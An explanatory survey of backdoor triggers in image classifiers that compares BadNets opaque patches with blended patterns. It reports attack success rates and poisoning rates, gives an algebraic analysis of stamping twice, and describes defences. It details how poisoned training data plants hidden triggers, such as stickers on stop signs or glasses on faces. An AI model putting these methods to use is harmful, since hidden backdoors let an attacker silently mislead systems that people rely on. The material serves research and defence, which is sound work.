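# Backdoor triggers in image classification: masks that overwrite pixels and patterns that blend with them

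## What a backdoor trigger is and when applying it twice matters

An image classifier is a program that learns from many labelled examples to give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "airliner". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier and that appears only when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but it gives a picture with the trigger the label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label.

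Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, called poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues proposed BadNets, which puts a small patch on some training images and changes their labels. At about the same time, Chen and colleagues introduced a version that blends the trigger into the image at partial opacity. Researchers still test new attacks and defences against these two triggers.

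Stamping the patch a second time in the same place changes nothing, because the pixels under it already have the patch's colours, but mixing the pattern in a second time makes it stronger. This can matter because defenders also stamp images, some of which may already carry the trigger.

### How the attack works

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants military jets to pass as civilian airliners. The attacker puts a small magenta square on some of the training images, changes their labels to "airliner", and returns them to the dataset. The victim then trains a model in the usual way. The model learns to associate the square with the label "airliner", so anyone can make it label a jet as an airliner by adding the square to the picture. A real attacker would choose a less conspicuous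 trigger. The paper cites success rates near 98% from altering as little as 0.1% of a dataset.

The attacker does not need to change the training procedure. Training lowers the sum of the penalties for wrong answers over all the training images. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that sum into a part for the unmarked images and a part for the marked ones, and ordinary training lowers both. The marked images share little except the mark, so the mark is the easiest cue for predicting their assigned labels.

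Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, describe two ways poisoned data could reach a victim. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or train the model on the victim's behalf. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, add an insider with write access to the training data. They consider simple fixed triggers more realistic than elaborate ones because an insider can plant them without any control over training. NIST, however, calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world. None of the cases it lists involved an image classifier; they hit a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

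Changed labels can expose the attack, because a picture of a ship labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images. They used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the roughly 300 worst fits.

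A clean-label attack avoids this by marking only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. Turner and colleagues found that this alone was ineffective, with only one class exceeding 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. The model can learn to classify a marked image of a bird as "bird" from the bird itself, without relying on the mark. They therefore distorted the images slightly before marking them, which made the content harder to recognise and the mark the easier cue. NIST judges clean-label attacks more realistic, though they typically need more poisoned images.

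### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

Three numbers describe almost every experiment in this field: the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equal classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so an attacker who alters 500 training images has a poisoning rate of 1%. If the victim's trained model labels 9,400 of the unmarked test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. The ASR is the share of test images from outside the target class that receive the target label when the trigger is applied. If 8,550 of those 9,000 images do, the ASR is 95%.

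Papers define the ASR slightly differently. Turner and colleagues and Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class, as in the example. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes them. Under that formula, a clean model with ten classes would score about 10% because it gives target-class images the target label anyway.

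In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate the poisoning rate as a percentage of the target class alone, so their 10% setting on a set of flower photographs puts the trigger on only about 2% of all the training images.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 150 images, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10. The patch reached an attack success rate of 100% with a clean accuracy of 94.7%, and the blended pattern reached 94.8% on both measures. An unpoisoned model scored 94.7% on clean images, so checking clean accuracy would not reveal either backdoor.

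Evaluating a defence sometimes requires a fourth number. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also reports how many marked images the model classifies correctly after a defence is applied. A defence can reduce the ASR to zero while the model still gives marked images wrong labels other than the attacker's target.

### One formula for both triggers

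A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. Let each run from 0 (black) to 1 (white); a colour picture has three numbers per pixel, and what follows applies to each of them. Write x for the original value at some pixel and p for the value that the trigger's pattern has there. The mask m is 1 where the trigger touches the picture and 0 elsewhere. The opacity α says how strongly the pattern counts against the original, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). Put a = αm, the weight of the pattern at that pixel. The trigger function T, which turns a clean image into a marked one, is then

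T(x) = (1 − a)x + ap

With α = 1, this is a binary-mask trigger, where a is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, so the result is p inside and x outside. With α strictly between 0 and 1, it is a blended trigger. For example, if a dark pixel, x = 0.2, is under a white part of the pattern, p = 1, the opaque patch turns it into 1. A blend at α = 0.2 turns it into 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, a slightly lighter grey.

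Other notations are equivalent. Aseervatham and colleagues cover both attacks with a three-term formula, x(1 − m) + (1 − α)xm + αmp, which simplifies to the one above when the terms in x are collected. Truong and colleagues reverse the mask, so that 1 marks the pixels the trigger leaves unchanged, and they call α "transparency" even though the trigger is opaque at α = 1. Guo and colleagues write separate formulas for the patch and the blend, but the blend formula reduces to the patch formula at a blending ratio of 1.

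The formula assumes that the pattern and the mask stay the same each time the trigger is applied. Truong and colleagues also tried a black square at a random position. Applying that trigger twice would usually put the second square somewhere else and overwrite more of the image, so the results below do not cover it.

### Stamping twice

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once: T(T(x)) = T(x). Here is the dark pixel again, with p = 1:

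| Trigger | Original | Stamped once | Stamped twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque patch (a = 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blend (a = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.488 |

The patch is idempotent and the blend is not. In general, for a single pixel:

T(T(x)) − T(x) = a(p − T(x)) = a(1 − a)(p − x).

If this is zero for every x, it is zero when x ≠ p, so a(1 − a) = 0 and a is 0 or 1.

Conversely, the difference is zero for both of those values. A trigger of this form is therefore idempotent for every image exactly when a is 0 or 1 at every pixel, meaning it is a binary mask (or does nothing at all). This algebra doesn't show how a trained model responds to a second stamp.

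Rounding creates a small exception. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so when a is below about 1/510, the blended image rounds back to the original, and the blend is idempotent only because it has no effect.

An operation is invertible if the original can be computed back from the result. The blend is invertible because anyone who knows a and p can solve for x = (T(x) − ap)/(1 − a), which here gives (0.36 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.2. In an uncompressed file, rounding limits the accuracy of the recovered value to within about one brightness level. The patch is not invertible because it turns both 0.2 and 0.7 into 1, so the original value can't be determined from the marked pixel. A trigger that is both idempotent and invertible must leave every image unchanged, since undoing one application of T on each side of T(T(x)) = T(x) gives T(x) = x. A defender who knows the blend can therefore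 hope to subtract it, but a patch erases the original pixels, and the defender can only guess them from the surrounding ones.

A fixed point is an image that stamping leaves unchanged, so T(x) = x. From the formula, this requires a = 0 or x = p at each pixel. For example, a white pixel stays white under either a white patch or a white blend. A patch and a blend with the same pattern and mask therefore have the same fixed points, which are the images that already show the full pattern. One stamp of the patch turns an image into a fixed point, while one stamp of the blend moves it only part of the way there.

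This matters when someone applies the trigger to an image that already carries it. Suppose a defender has worked out the trigger and applies it to a whole training set, including the poisoned images. A patch leaves the poisoned images unchanged, but a blended trigger becomes stronger in them than the attacker made it, so the data now contains the trigger at two strengths.

### Where a defender can act

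Guo and colleagues sort defences by what the defender inspects. Whoever trains the model can examine the training data and remove suspicious images. NIST notes that this works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. Inspecting training data doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. Wu and colleagues treat changes to the training procedure as a separate stage, but those changes also require the poisoned data and control over training.

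A defender can also test the trained model for a backdoor, try to reconstruct the trigger from it, or repair it by removing parts of the network or training it further. Truong and colleagues found that a few rounds of extra training on clean images sharply reduced the attack success rate, although one of their three architectures still gave the target label to almost 20% of images with a black square.

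Finally, the defender can check each incoming image while the model is in use. Some of these methods need only the model's predictions. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes one called TRIM, which divides the image into regions, paints over candidate regions one at a time with plausible content, and looks for those whose removal changes the label. It then repaints the suspicious regions in the original image and runs the model on the result.

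### Why a measured difference need not come from idempotence

Wu and colleagues found that most defences remove BadNets easily, while Blended stayed hard to remove across four datasets. This doesn't show that idempotence is the cause, because the two attacks, as researchers usually run them, also differ in size, pattern and opacity. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes BadNets as a fixed patch, typically in a corner, and Blended as a pattern over the entire image. *BaDExpert* (2023) uses typical settings, with a 3×3 patch for BadNets and a 32×32 picture of Hello Kitty at 20% opacity for Blended. On a 32×32 image, the patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels and the cartoon covers all of them.

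A trigger's size and opacity change together because a larger trigger is easier to notice. Truong and colleagues left their black square opaque because it covers so little of the picture. For patterns over the whole image, they chose the highest opacity before the change became completely apparent, which was 0.1 for one pattern and 0.5 for another.

Which trigger is less visible depends on the measure. Suppose every pixel under the trigger starts 0.5 away from the pattern. The 3×3 patch then changes the image by 4.5 in total, and no pixel by more than 0.5. The full-size blend at 20% changes it by about 102 in total, and no pixel by more than 0.1. Tajalli and colleagues found that small patches can score well on measures that add up the changes and badly on a measure of the largest single change.

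Which of the two triggers is harder to detect also depends on the test setting. *SCR* (2026) reports results for nine methods of finding poisoned training images, with both attacks at a 1% poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, one of these methods, FLARE, scored 7.0 on BadNets and 97.8 on Blended. In another setting, it scored 100 on BadNets and 0.1 on Blended. Whether each trigger is idempotent does not change between settings, so idempotence alone cannot explain the reversal.

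A fairer comparison would keep the patch and change only its opacity. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) sets up its attacks this way, using the same 3×3 white patch on CIFAR-10, once opaque and once at a weight of 0.2. This rules out size and pattern as explanations but not visibility, because lowering the opacity makes the patch fainter as well as ending its idempotence. A patch can also fail to be idempotent by very little. At α = 0.99, a second stamp moves a pixel by less than 0.01, which would probably make no difference to a classifier. The size of the second change, α(1 − α)(p − x), is therefore a better guide to how a second stamp might affect a model than whether the patch is idempotent. It is largest at α = 0.5, where the second stamp moves each pixel by a quarter of its original distance from the pattern.

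## BadNets: a patch that overwrites pixels

The opaque patch comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They assume a victim who pays a cloud company to train a model, or downloads a trained one and adapts it. The victim chooses the network's architecture and checks the model's accuracy on images that the trainer has never seen. The attacker controls everything else and could set the network's weights by hand. In the experiments, though, Gu and colleagues mostly just poisoned the training data. In some runs they also had to adjust the training settings to get the network to learn the poisoned data, which an attacker who can only tamper with a dataset can't do.

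### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. An ordinary network labelled 99.5% of them correctly. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers in the bottom right corner: a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit would already contain a trigger and set off the backdoor by accident.

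BadNets poisoned the training set by adding marked copies of randomly chosen training images, each copy labelled as the attacker wanted. The original images stayed in the set.

BadNets tested the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every way of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary network. When one of an image's 784 pixels was changed to add the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time, with the lowest rate for turning a 1 into a 5.

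In a harder version of the attack, the attacker wants the network to label every marked digit as the next digit up, so the network has to recognize the digit as well as detect the mark. The backdoored network failed to give the intended label on 0.56% of marked images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.50%. In the first layer of these networks, Gu and colleagues found filters (small pattern detectors that a network learns) that seemed to respond specifically to the trigger.

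These attacks poisoned a large share of the training set by later standards. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues plotted error rates with marked images making up 10%, 33% and 50% of the training set. The method can't go beyond 50%, since at that point every image has a marked copy. As the share of marked images grew, the attack failed less often and the network made more errors on clean images, but 10% was already enough for the attack to work.

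### Traffic signs and a sticker

The second set of experiments used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that finds each sign and classifies it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. The dataset comes with a box around every sign, which Gu and colleagues used to place the trigger and scale it, though they could not tilt it to match the sign's angle. They do not state a poisoning rate for these experiments. The goal was to make marked stop signs pass as speed limits:

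| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues argue from the first column that the backdoored networks would pass a user's accuracy check, which seems right if the user looks only at the average. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 12 percentage points with the bomb trigger, so a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

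BadNets reports a physical test in which the researchers stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it would work from other distances or angles.

BadNets also tests whether the backdoor survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. The experiment kept the early layers of a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained the later ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Before releasing the US network, an attacker can widen the gap by amplifying the neurons that fire only for the trigger. Amplifying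 them by a factor of 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. The 25% drop reported in the abstract seems to refer to this strengthened version (70.2 − 45.1 = 25.1), since the plain backdoor lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger by only 8.6 points.

### The patch as a baseline today

Researchers who test new defences against BadNets usually choose their own patch. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses a coloured 2×2 square. *GARD* (2026) applies the attack to models trained on captioned images, with a 16×16 yellow patch in 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs. BadNets is one of the ten attacks in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), where the default poisoning rate is 10%. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues covers 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings.

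"BadNets" in a table of results therefore refers to a family of triggers, so two papers' numbers for it may not be comparable. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) set out to measure the effects of poisoning rate and of the trigger's size, position and colour because researchers had not established which matter most.

The number of poisoned images that an attacker needs varies between studies. *TARE* (2026) reports that ten BadNets images in a training set of 50,000 had almost no effect. The attack success rate was 0.86%, compared with 0.77% for models that had never seen the trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues report a success rate of 97.57% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or five images. However, they used a larger 7×7 patch, which they designed to act on a filter in the network's first layer. They also picked new images to poison in each of 200 passes through the data,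 so the network could have seen up to 1,000 different marked images.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* compared an opaque patch with a faint one by testing whether other programs could recognise backdoored networks from their weights alone. It used 200 backdoored networks for each patch. A detector that treats the network as a graph scored 0.977 for the opaque patch and 0.454 for the faint one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A simpler detector based on summary statistics of the weights scored 0.986 and 0.999. Opacity affects the traces that a trigger leaves in the weights, but which trigger is easier to detect depends on the detector.

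### What overwriting destroys

The results below follow from the definition of a patch, not from experiments, except where a study is named. R denotes the region that the patch covers.

Stamping a patch onto a marked image leaves it unchanged, so every marked image is a fixed point of stamping. Conversely, every fixed point is a marked image, because it is a stamped version of itself. Nobody can tell from the image alone whether it was stamped once, ten times, or never and just happened to contain the patch. This is why it mattered that the corner of every clean MNIST digit was dark.

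The patch erases the original pixels inside R. With the single-pixel trigger, up to 256 different clean images become the same marked image, one for each possible brightness of the original pixel. A 3×3 patch on a colour image overwrites 27 numbers, so about 10⁶⁵ possible images become the same marked image. But nearly all of those would have random noise under the patch, so defences that fill in the covered area can often estimate the original pixels well.

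The original images may still exist elsewhere. In the MNIST experiments, the training set contained every original alongside its marked copy, so anyone with access to the data could have found the trigger by searching for pairs of images that differ only in one corner. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, the attacker stamps the training images rather than copies of them, which leaves no such pairs.

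Losing the original pixels can also limit the attacker. If several clean images become identical once marked, the classifier has to give all the marked versions the same label. This doesn't matter if the attack has a single target label. But if the target label depends on the original content, as in the next-digit-up attack, the patch has to leave that content legible, as one corner pixel does. A patch over the whole digit would make the intended label impossible to work out.

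In Gu and colleagues' sign experiments, the network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly but only 82.0% of signs with a yellow square on them. This gives a rough idea of how much a larger patch reduces accuracy by hiding pixels, though some of the drop may occur because the square itself misleads the network.

### Two patches and the covering rule

Suppose patch A overwrites region R_A and patch B overwrites region R_B. If the regions are disjoint, the order makes no difference, because neither patch touches the other's pixels. Where they overlap, the later patch wins. Take three pixels in a row. A paints the left and middle ones white (1), and B paints the middle and right ones black (0):

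| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two patches therefore commute (give the same result in either order) exactly when their patterns agree wherever their regions overlap. Applying two patches in sequence is equivalent to applying one patch that covers both regions, so any fixed sequence of overwrites is also idempotent.

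If R_B contains the whole of R_A, nothing of A remains:

T_B(T_A(x)) = T_B(x) for every image x.

Both sides show B's pattern inside R_B and the original image outside it, because A changes no pixels outside R_B. This is the covering rule, which says that a later overwrite removes the attacker's mark if it covers the attacker's whole region, whatever pattern it uses. Idempotence is the special case in which B is the same patch as A.

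The rule is useful to a defender, who needs to know only where the trigger could be, not its colours. The defender also usually acts last, because the attacker has to put a sticker on the sign before the camera takes the picture and poison a dataset before the victim trains on it. Once the defender has covered the area where the trigger could be, a marked image and its clean original are identical, so no classifier can treat them differently.

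If B shows the attacker's own pattern in the attacker's region, the equation still holds, but every image now carries the trigger, as when a defender stamps a whole dataset with the trigger itself. The cover must also be fully opaque, and its colours must not depend on the pixels underneath, or information about the mark could leak through.

Finally, the cover has to contain all of R_A. Any pixel of R_A left uncovered keeps the attacker's colour, and we can't tell from the algebra whether a classifier would still respond to those pixels. A defender who covers a large area to be safe also destroys more of the picture.

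### Patches that move and patches with soft edges

A backdoor is easier to defend against when its trigger has a fixed position. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner and then moved the patch in the test images. A shift of two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Flipping every incoming image had a larger effect. In one network, it cut the success rate to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. They also found that an attacker can make the backdoor much more robust by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training.

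*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an attack that gives each image a patch with a random pattern, at a location chosen randomly from a fixed set. When there are several target labels, no two share a location.

Stamping is no longer idempotent when the patch is placed at random. A 3×3 patch has 900 possible positions on a 32×32 image. If all positions are equally likely for each stamp, two stamps leave two separate patches about 97% of the time and coincide exactly once in 900. If the pattern is also random, even a second stamp in the same place would change the image. With several target labels, a second stamp could leave an image with marks for two different labels, and the definitions don't determine which one the network would predict.

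Such a trigger is no longer strictly a function that turns each image into one marked image, so Esfandiari and colleagues define a trigger as a rule that gives each image a probability distribution over marked images. Each draw is still an ordinary patch that is idempotent and obeys the covering rule, so the failure comes from redrawing. But a defender who wants to cover the patch without first finding it has to cover every position where it could be, which may be the whole image.

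The sign experiments fall in between. The sticker's position varies from photograph to photograph, but it depends only on the box around the sign. A second digital stamp with the same box therefore lands exactly on the first, though a second Post-it placed by hand would probably be slightly off.

Soft edges cause a milder failure. Li and colleagues write the stamping formula with a separate opacity for each pixel, so a patch can be opaque in the middle and partly transparent at its border. Resizing an image after stamping it can produce such a border, because the new edge pixels mix patch and background. Suppose a white patch has a border with opacity 0.5 and lies on an area with brightness 0.2. The first stamp raises the border's brightness to 0.6 and the second raises it to 0.8, while the middle is at 1 after both. Stamping is also invertible at the border, as with any blend, but not in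 the middle. An opaque cover still removes the whole patch if it extends over the border.

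## Blended injection: a pattern mixed into the picture

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave the attacker much less power than Gu and colleagues did. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add a small number of labelled pictures to that data. Their example is an insider at a firm whose doors open by face recognition, who wants the system to mistake them for a colleague with access to more rooms. Because someone may look through the training pictures, the trigger should also be hard to see, so they mix it into the picture at low opacity.

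### The face-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues used stills from YouTube videos, keeping only people with at least 100 images. This left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They trained a network called DeepID from scratch, and it identified 97.83% of clean test images correctly. They count an answer only if the network gives it a probability above 0.85, which is a stricter criterion than usual. Each pass through the data used 90 images per person, or 115,470 in total, so at most 90 of the images in a pass could be poisoned, however many the attacker added under the target's name.

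Their simplest attack works on a single photograph of a face and has no trigger that could be added to other pictures. The attacker makes five copies of the photograph with slight random noise and labels them with the target's name. In ten trials, the network always gave that name to the photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. A pattern needs more poisoned images, but it works on anyone's picture.

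In the blended attack, the pattern covers the whole picture, so the mask is 1 everywhere and T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a sheet of random noise. They blended the pattern into face images from outside the training and test sets, labelled the results with a randomly chosen target, and added them to the training data. They also chose the opacity separately for training and for use. A low opacity hides the pattern from anyone who checks the training data, and a high one makes the attack more reliable once the system is running. These are some of their success rates:

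| Pattern | Opacity in training | Poisoned images | ASR at opacity 0.1 | ASR at opacity 0.2 | ASR at opacity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 577 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
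| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

The 115 images are about 0.02% of the dataset. At an opacity of 0.02, the cartoon changes each brightness value by at most about 5 levels out of 255, and it still produced a working backdoor. Chen and colleagues' summary reports a success rate above 97% from 115 images, but that rate applies to noise blended at 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use. With 0.2 at both stages, the rate was 53.7%. They never tested the cartoon at the opacity it had in training.

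Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images and was 95.59% in the worst case with 1,154. The network never assigned the target label to pictures with a different pattern. When Chen and colleagues gave it the pattern without a face, it always predicted the target label.

At the same opacity, people notice the noise less than the cartoon, which looks like a watermark at 0.2. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) shows that the cartoon is easy to find on a plain white background and much harder to find on a busy one, so an attacker can hide it better by choosing which images to poison.

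### Glasses as a trigger

An attacker who blends a pattern over the whole picture has to alter the digital image between the camera and the classifier. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried glasses, which an attacker can wear. Glasses pasted opaquely onto a face are a binary-mask trigger, and with a medium-sized pair, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of around 90%.

They then combined the two ideas by making the glasses faint in the training images (α = 0.2) and opaque when the backdoor was used. Their formula is equivalent to the general one above, with both a mask and an opacity. Medium or large purple sunglasses still exceeded 90% with 57 poisoned images, while large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images to do equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they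 cover more of the face. That seems plausible, although the two pairs also differ in colour.

To test the attack physically, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. To attack with one person's photographs, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited faces. With 40 poisoned images, all five sunglasses photographs of two people fooled the network. For the other three people, some sunglasses photographs still failed with 200 poisoned images. With the reading glasses, 80 poisoned images were enough for at least one photograph of each person to fool the network. The test is small, but it covers more angles than the single photograph of a stop sign in *BadNets*.

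Chen and colleagues also tried some defences. Discarding the 5% of training images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones, though they tested this on the faint glasses and the single-photograph attack, not on the full-picture blend. They also attacked VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained on clean faces, by retraining only its last layer on the poisoned data, which left the earlier layers clean. The cartoon was then harder to plant. Blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, it needed 1,154 poisoned images for a success rate of 92.7%, whereas 230 had given 95.7% on DeepID. The noise was easier to plant, with 11 images giving 99.86%.

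### Comparing blends with patches

Most later experiments use the earlier cartoon at 20% opacity, which is more visible than the faintest blends that Chen and colleagues tried. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) use this setting in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, as does *RPP* (2026), which proposes a way to detect poisoned images. BackdoorBench's documentation page *attack.Blended* lists separate opacities for training and test images, so the software still allows the original design. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that its blended trigger is also perceptible. Its attacks on versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had an average success rate of 99.73% on classes seen during tuning and 97.65% on unseen ones.

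Truong and colleagues made an early attempt to compare trigger types and opacities systematically in 2020. They blended a grey sine wave over the whole picture at 0.1 opacity and compared it with an opaque black square on three network architectures. On CIFAR-10, the wave reached success rates of 90%, 63% and 79%, against 74%, 74% and 67% for the square. On photographs of flowers, the square did much better, with 75%, 65% and 33% against 24%, 18% and 14% for the wave. They also built a second full-picture pattern from the directions in which the training images vary least. Blended at 0.5 opacity, it had success rates from 6% to 55%.

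Truong and colleagues also varied the opacity of both full-picture patterns. Higher opacity could make the attack much more successful, but the patterns were plainly visible at the most successful settings. At full opacity (α = 1), every marked picture is just the pattern, so the network gives them all the same label and the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. One set of runs at this setting had a rate of 0%, which Truong and colleagues attributed to chance in where training stopped. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the network always gave the pattern alone the target label.

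More recent results mostly favour the patch. In Abad and colleagues' tests at a 10% poisoning rate, across three datasets and two architectures, BadNets reached 94.8% to 99.9%, while the blend reached 81.0% to 90.7%. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) used five target classes and altered only 0.1% of the images. Triggers that replace pixels reached about 90%, and blended ones stayed below 80%. The paper's explanation is that a pattern over the whole image interferes with the features the network uses to recognise the original object, and an attack with several target labels depends on those features.

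With very few poisoned images, though, blending may work better. Ten BadNets images in CIFAR-10 had almost no effect, but *TARE* reports that ten blended images raised the success rate to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for models that had never seen the pattern. Perhaps a network learns a pattern over the whole picture more quickly but responds more reliably to a small patch once it has learned it. As in the earlier comparisons, differences in size and pattern could also explain these results.

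### Blending the same pattern repeatedly

The results from here on follow from the formula, not from experiments, except where a study is named. Brightness runs from 0 to 255.

One blend moves a pixel part of the way towards the pattern. The distance left is

p − T(x) = p − (1 − α)x − αp = (1 − α)(p − x),

so each application multiplies the distance by 1 − α. After n applications the distance is (1 − α)ⁿ(p − x), and the pixel is

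xₙ = (1 − α)ⁿx + (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)p.

This is again a blend of x and p, with an effective opacity of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For a pixel with brightness 100 under a pattern with brightness 250, at α = 0.2:

| Applications | Effective opacity | Pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 154 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 173.2 |

Each new blend also fades the result of earlier blends, so their opacities don't add up. With α below 1, repeated blending brings the pixel closer to the pattern but never all the way to it.

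Blending a pattern in repeatedly only changes its opacity, so an experiment with different opacities in training and in use shows roughly what repeated blending would do. Chen and colleagues trained a network on the noise at an opacity of 0.2 and tested it at 0.5, close to the 0.488 that three applications at 0.2 would give. With 115 poisoned images, the higher opacity raised the success rate from 53.7% to 97.4%. With the cartoon, they went from 0.02 to 0.2, which corresponds to about 11 applications. A stronger pattern helped the attacker throughout their table, although *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies have commonly assumed an exact match between training and use to be best.

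If the picture is rounded to whole brightness levels after every blend, repeated blending stops changing it before it fully matches the pattern. The pixel in the example goes through 130, 154 and 173, and reaches 248 after 19 blends. Another blend gives 0.8 × 248 + 50 = 248.4, which rounds back to 248, so the pixel stays two levels short of the pattern.

### Undoing a blend

As noted earlier, anyone who knows the opacity and the pattern can undo a blend by subtracting the pattern's share and rescaling what is left:

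x = (T(x) − αp)/(1 − α).

In the example, (130 − 50)/0.8 = 100.

The rounding error in the recovered picture grows with the opacity α. Storing a blended value as a whole number can shift it by up to 0.5, and dividing by 1 − α enlarges that maximum error to 0.5/(1 − α). This is 0.625 brightness levels at α = 0.2, 1 at α = 0.5, and 5 at α = 0.9.

Some original pixel values also become indistinguishable. At α = 0.2 with a pattern value of 250, a pixel of 102 becomes 131.6 and a pixel of 103 becomes 132.4. Both round to 132 in the file, for which the formula returns 102.5. The 256 possible brightness levels share only 205 stored values, so there are 51 such pairs. For the other 154 levels, rounding the formula's result gives the original. Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding can make the result wrong by a full level.

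Repeated blends can also be undone one at a time. The pixel that reached 173.2 after three applications is saved as 173, and three inversions give 99.6 instead of 100. The inversions multiply the rounding error of 0.2 by 1/0.8³, or almost 2.

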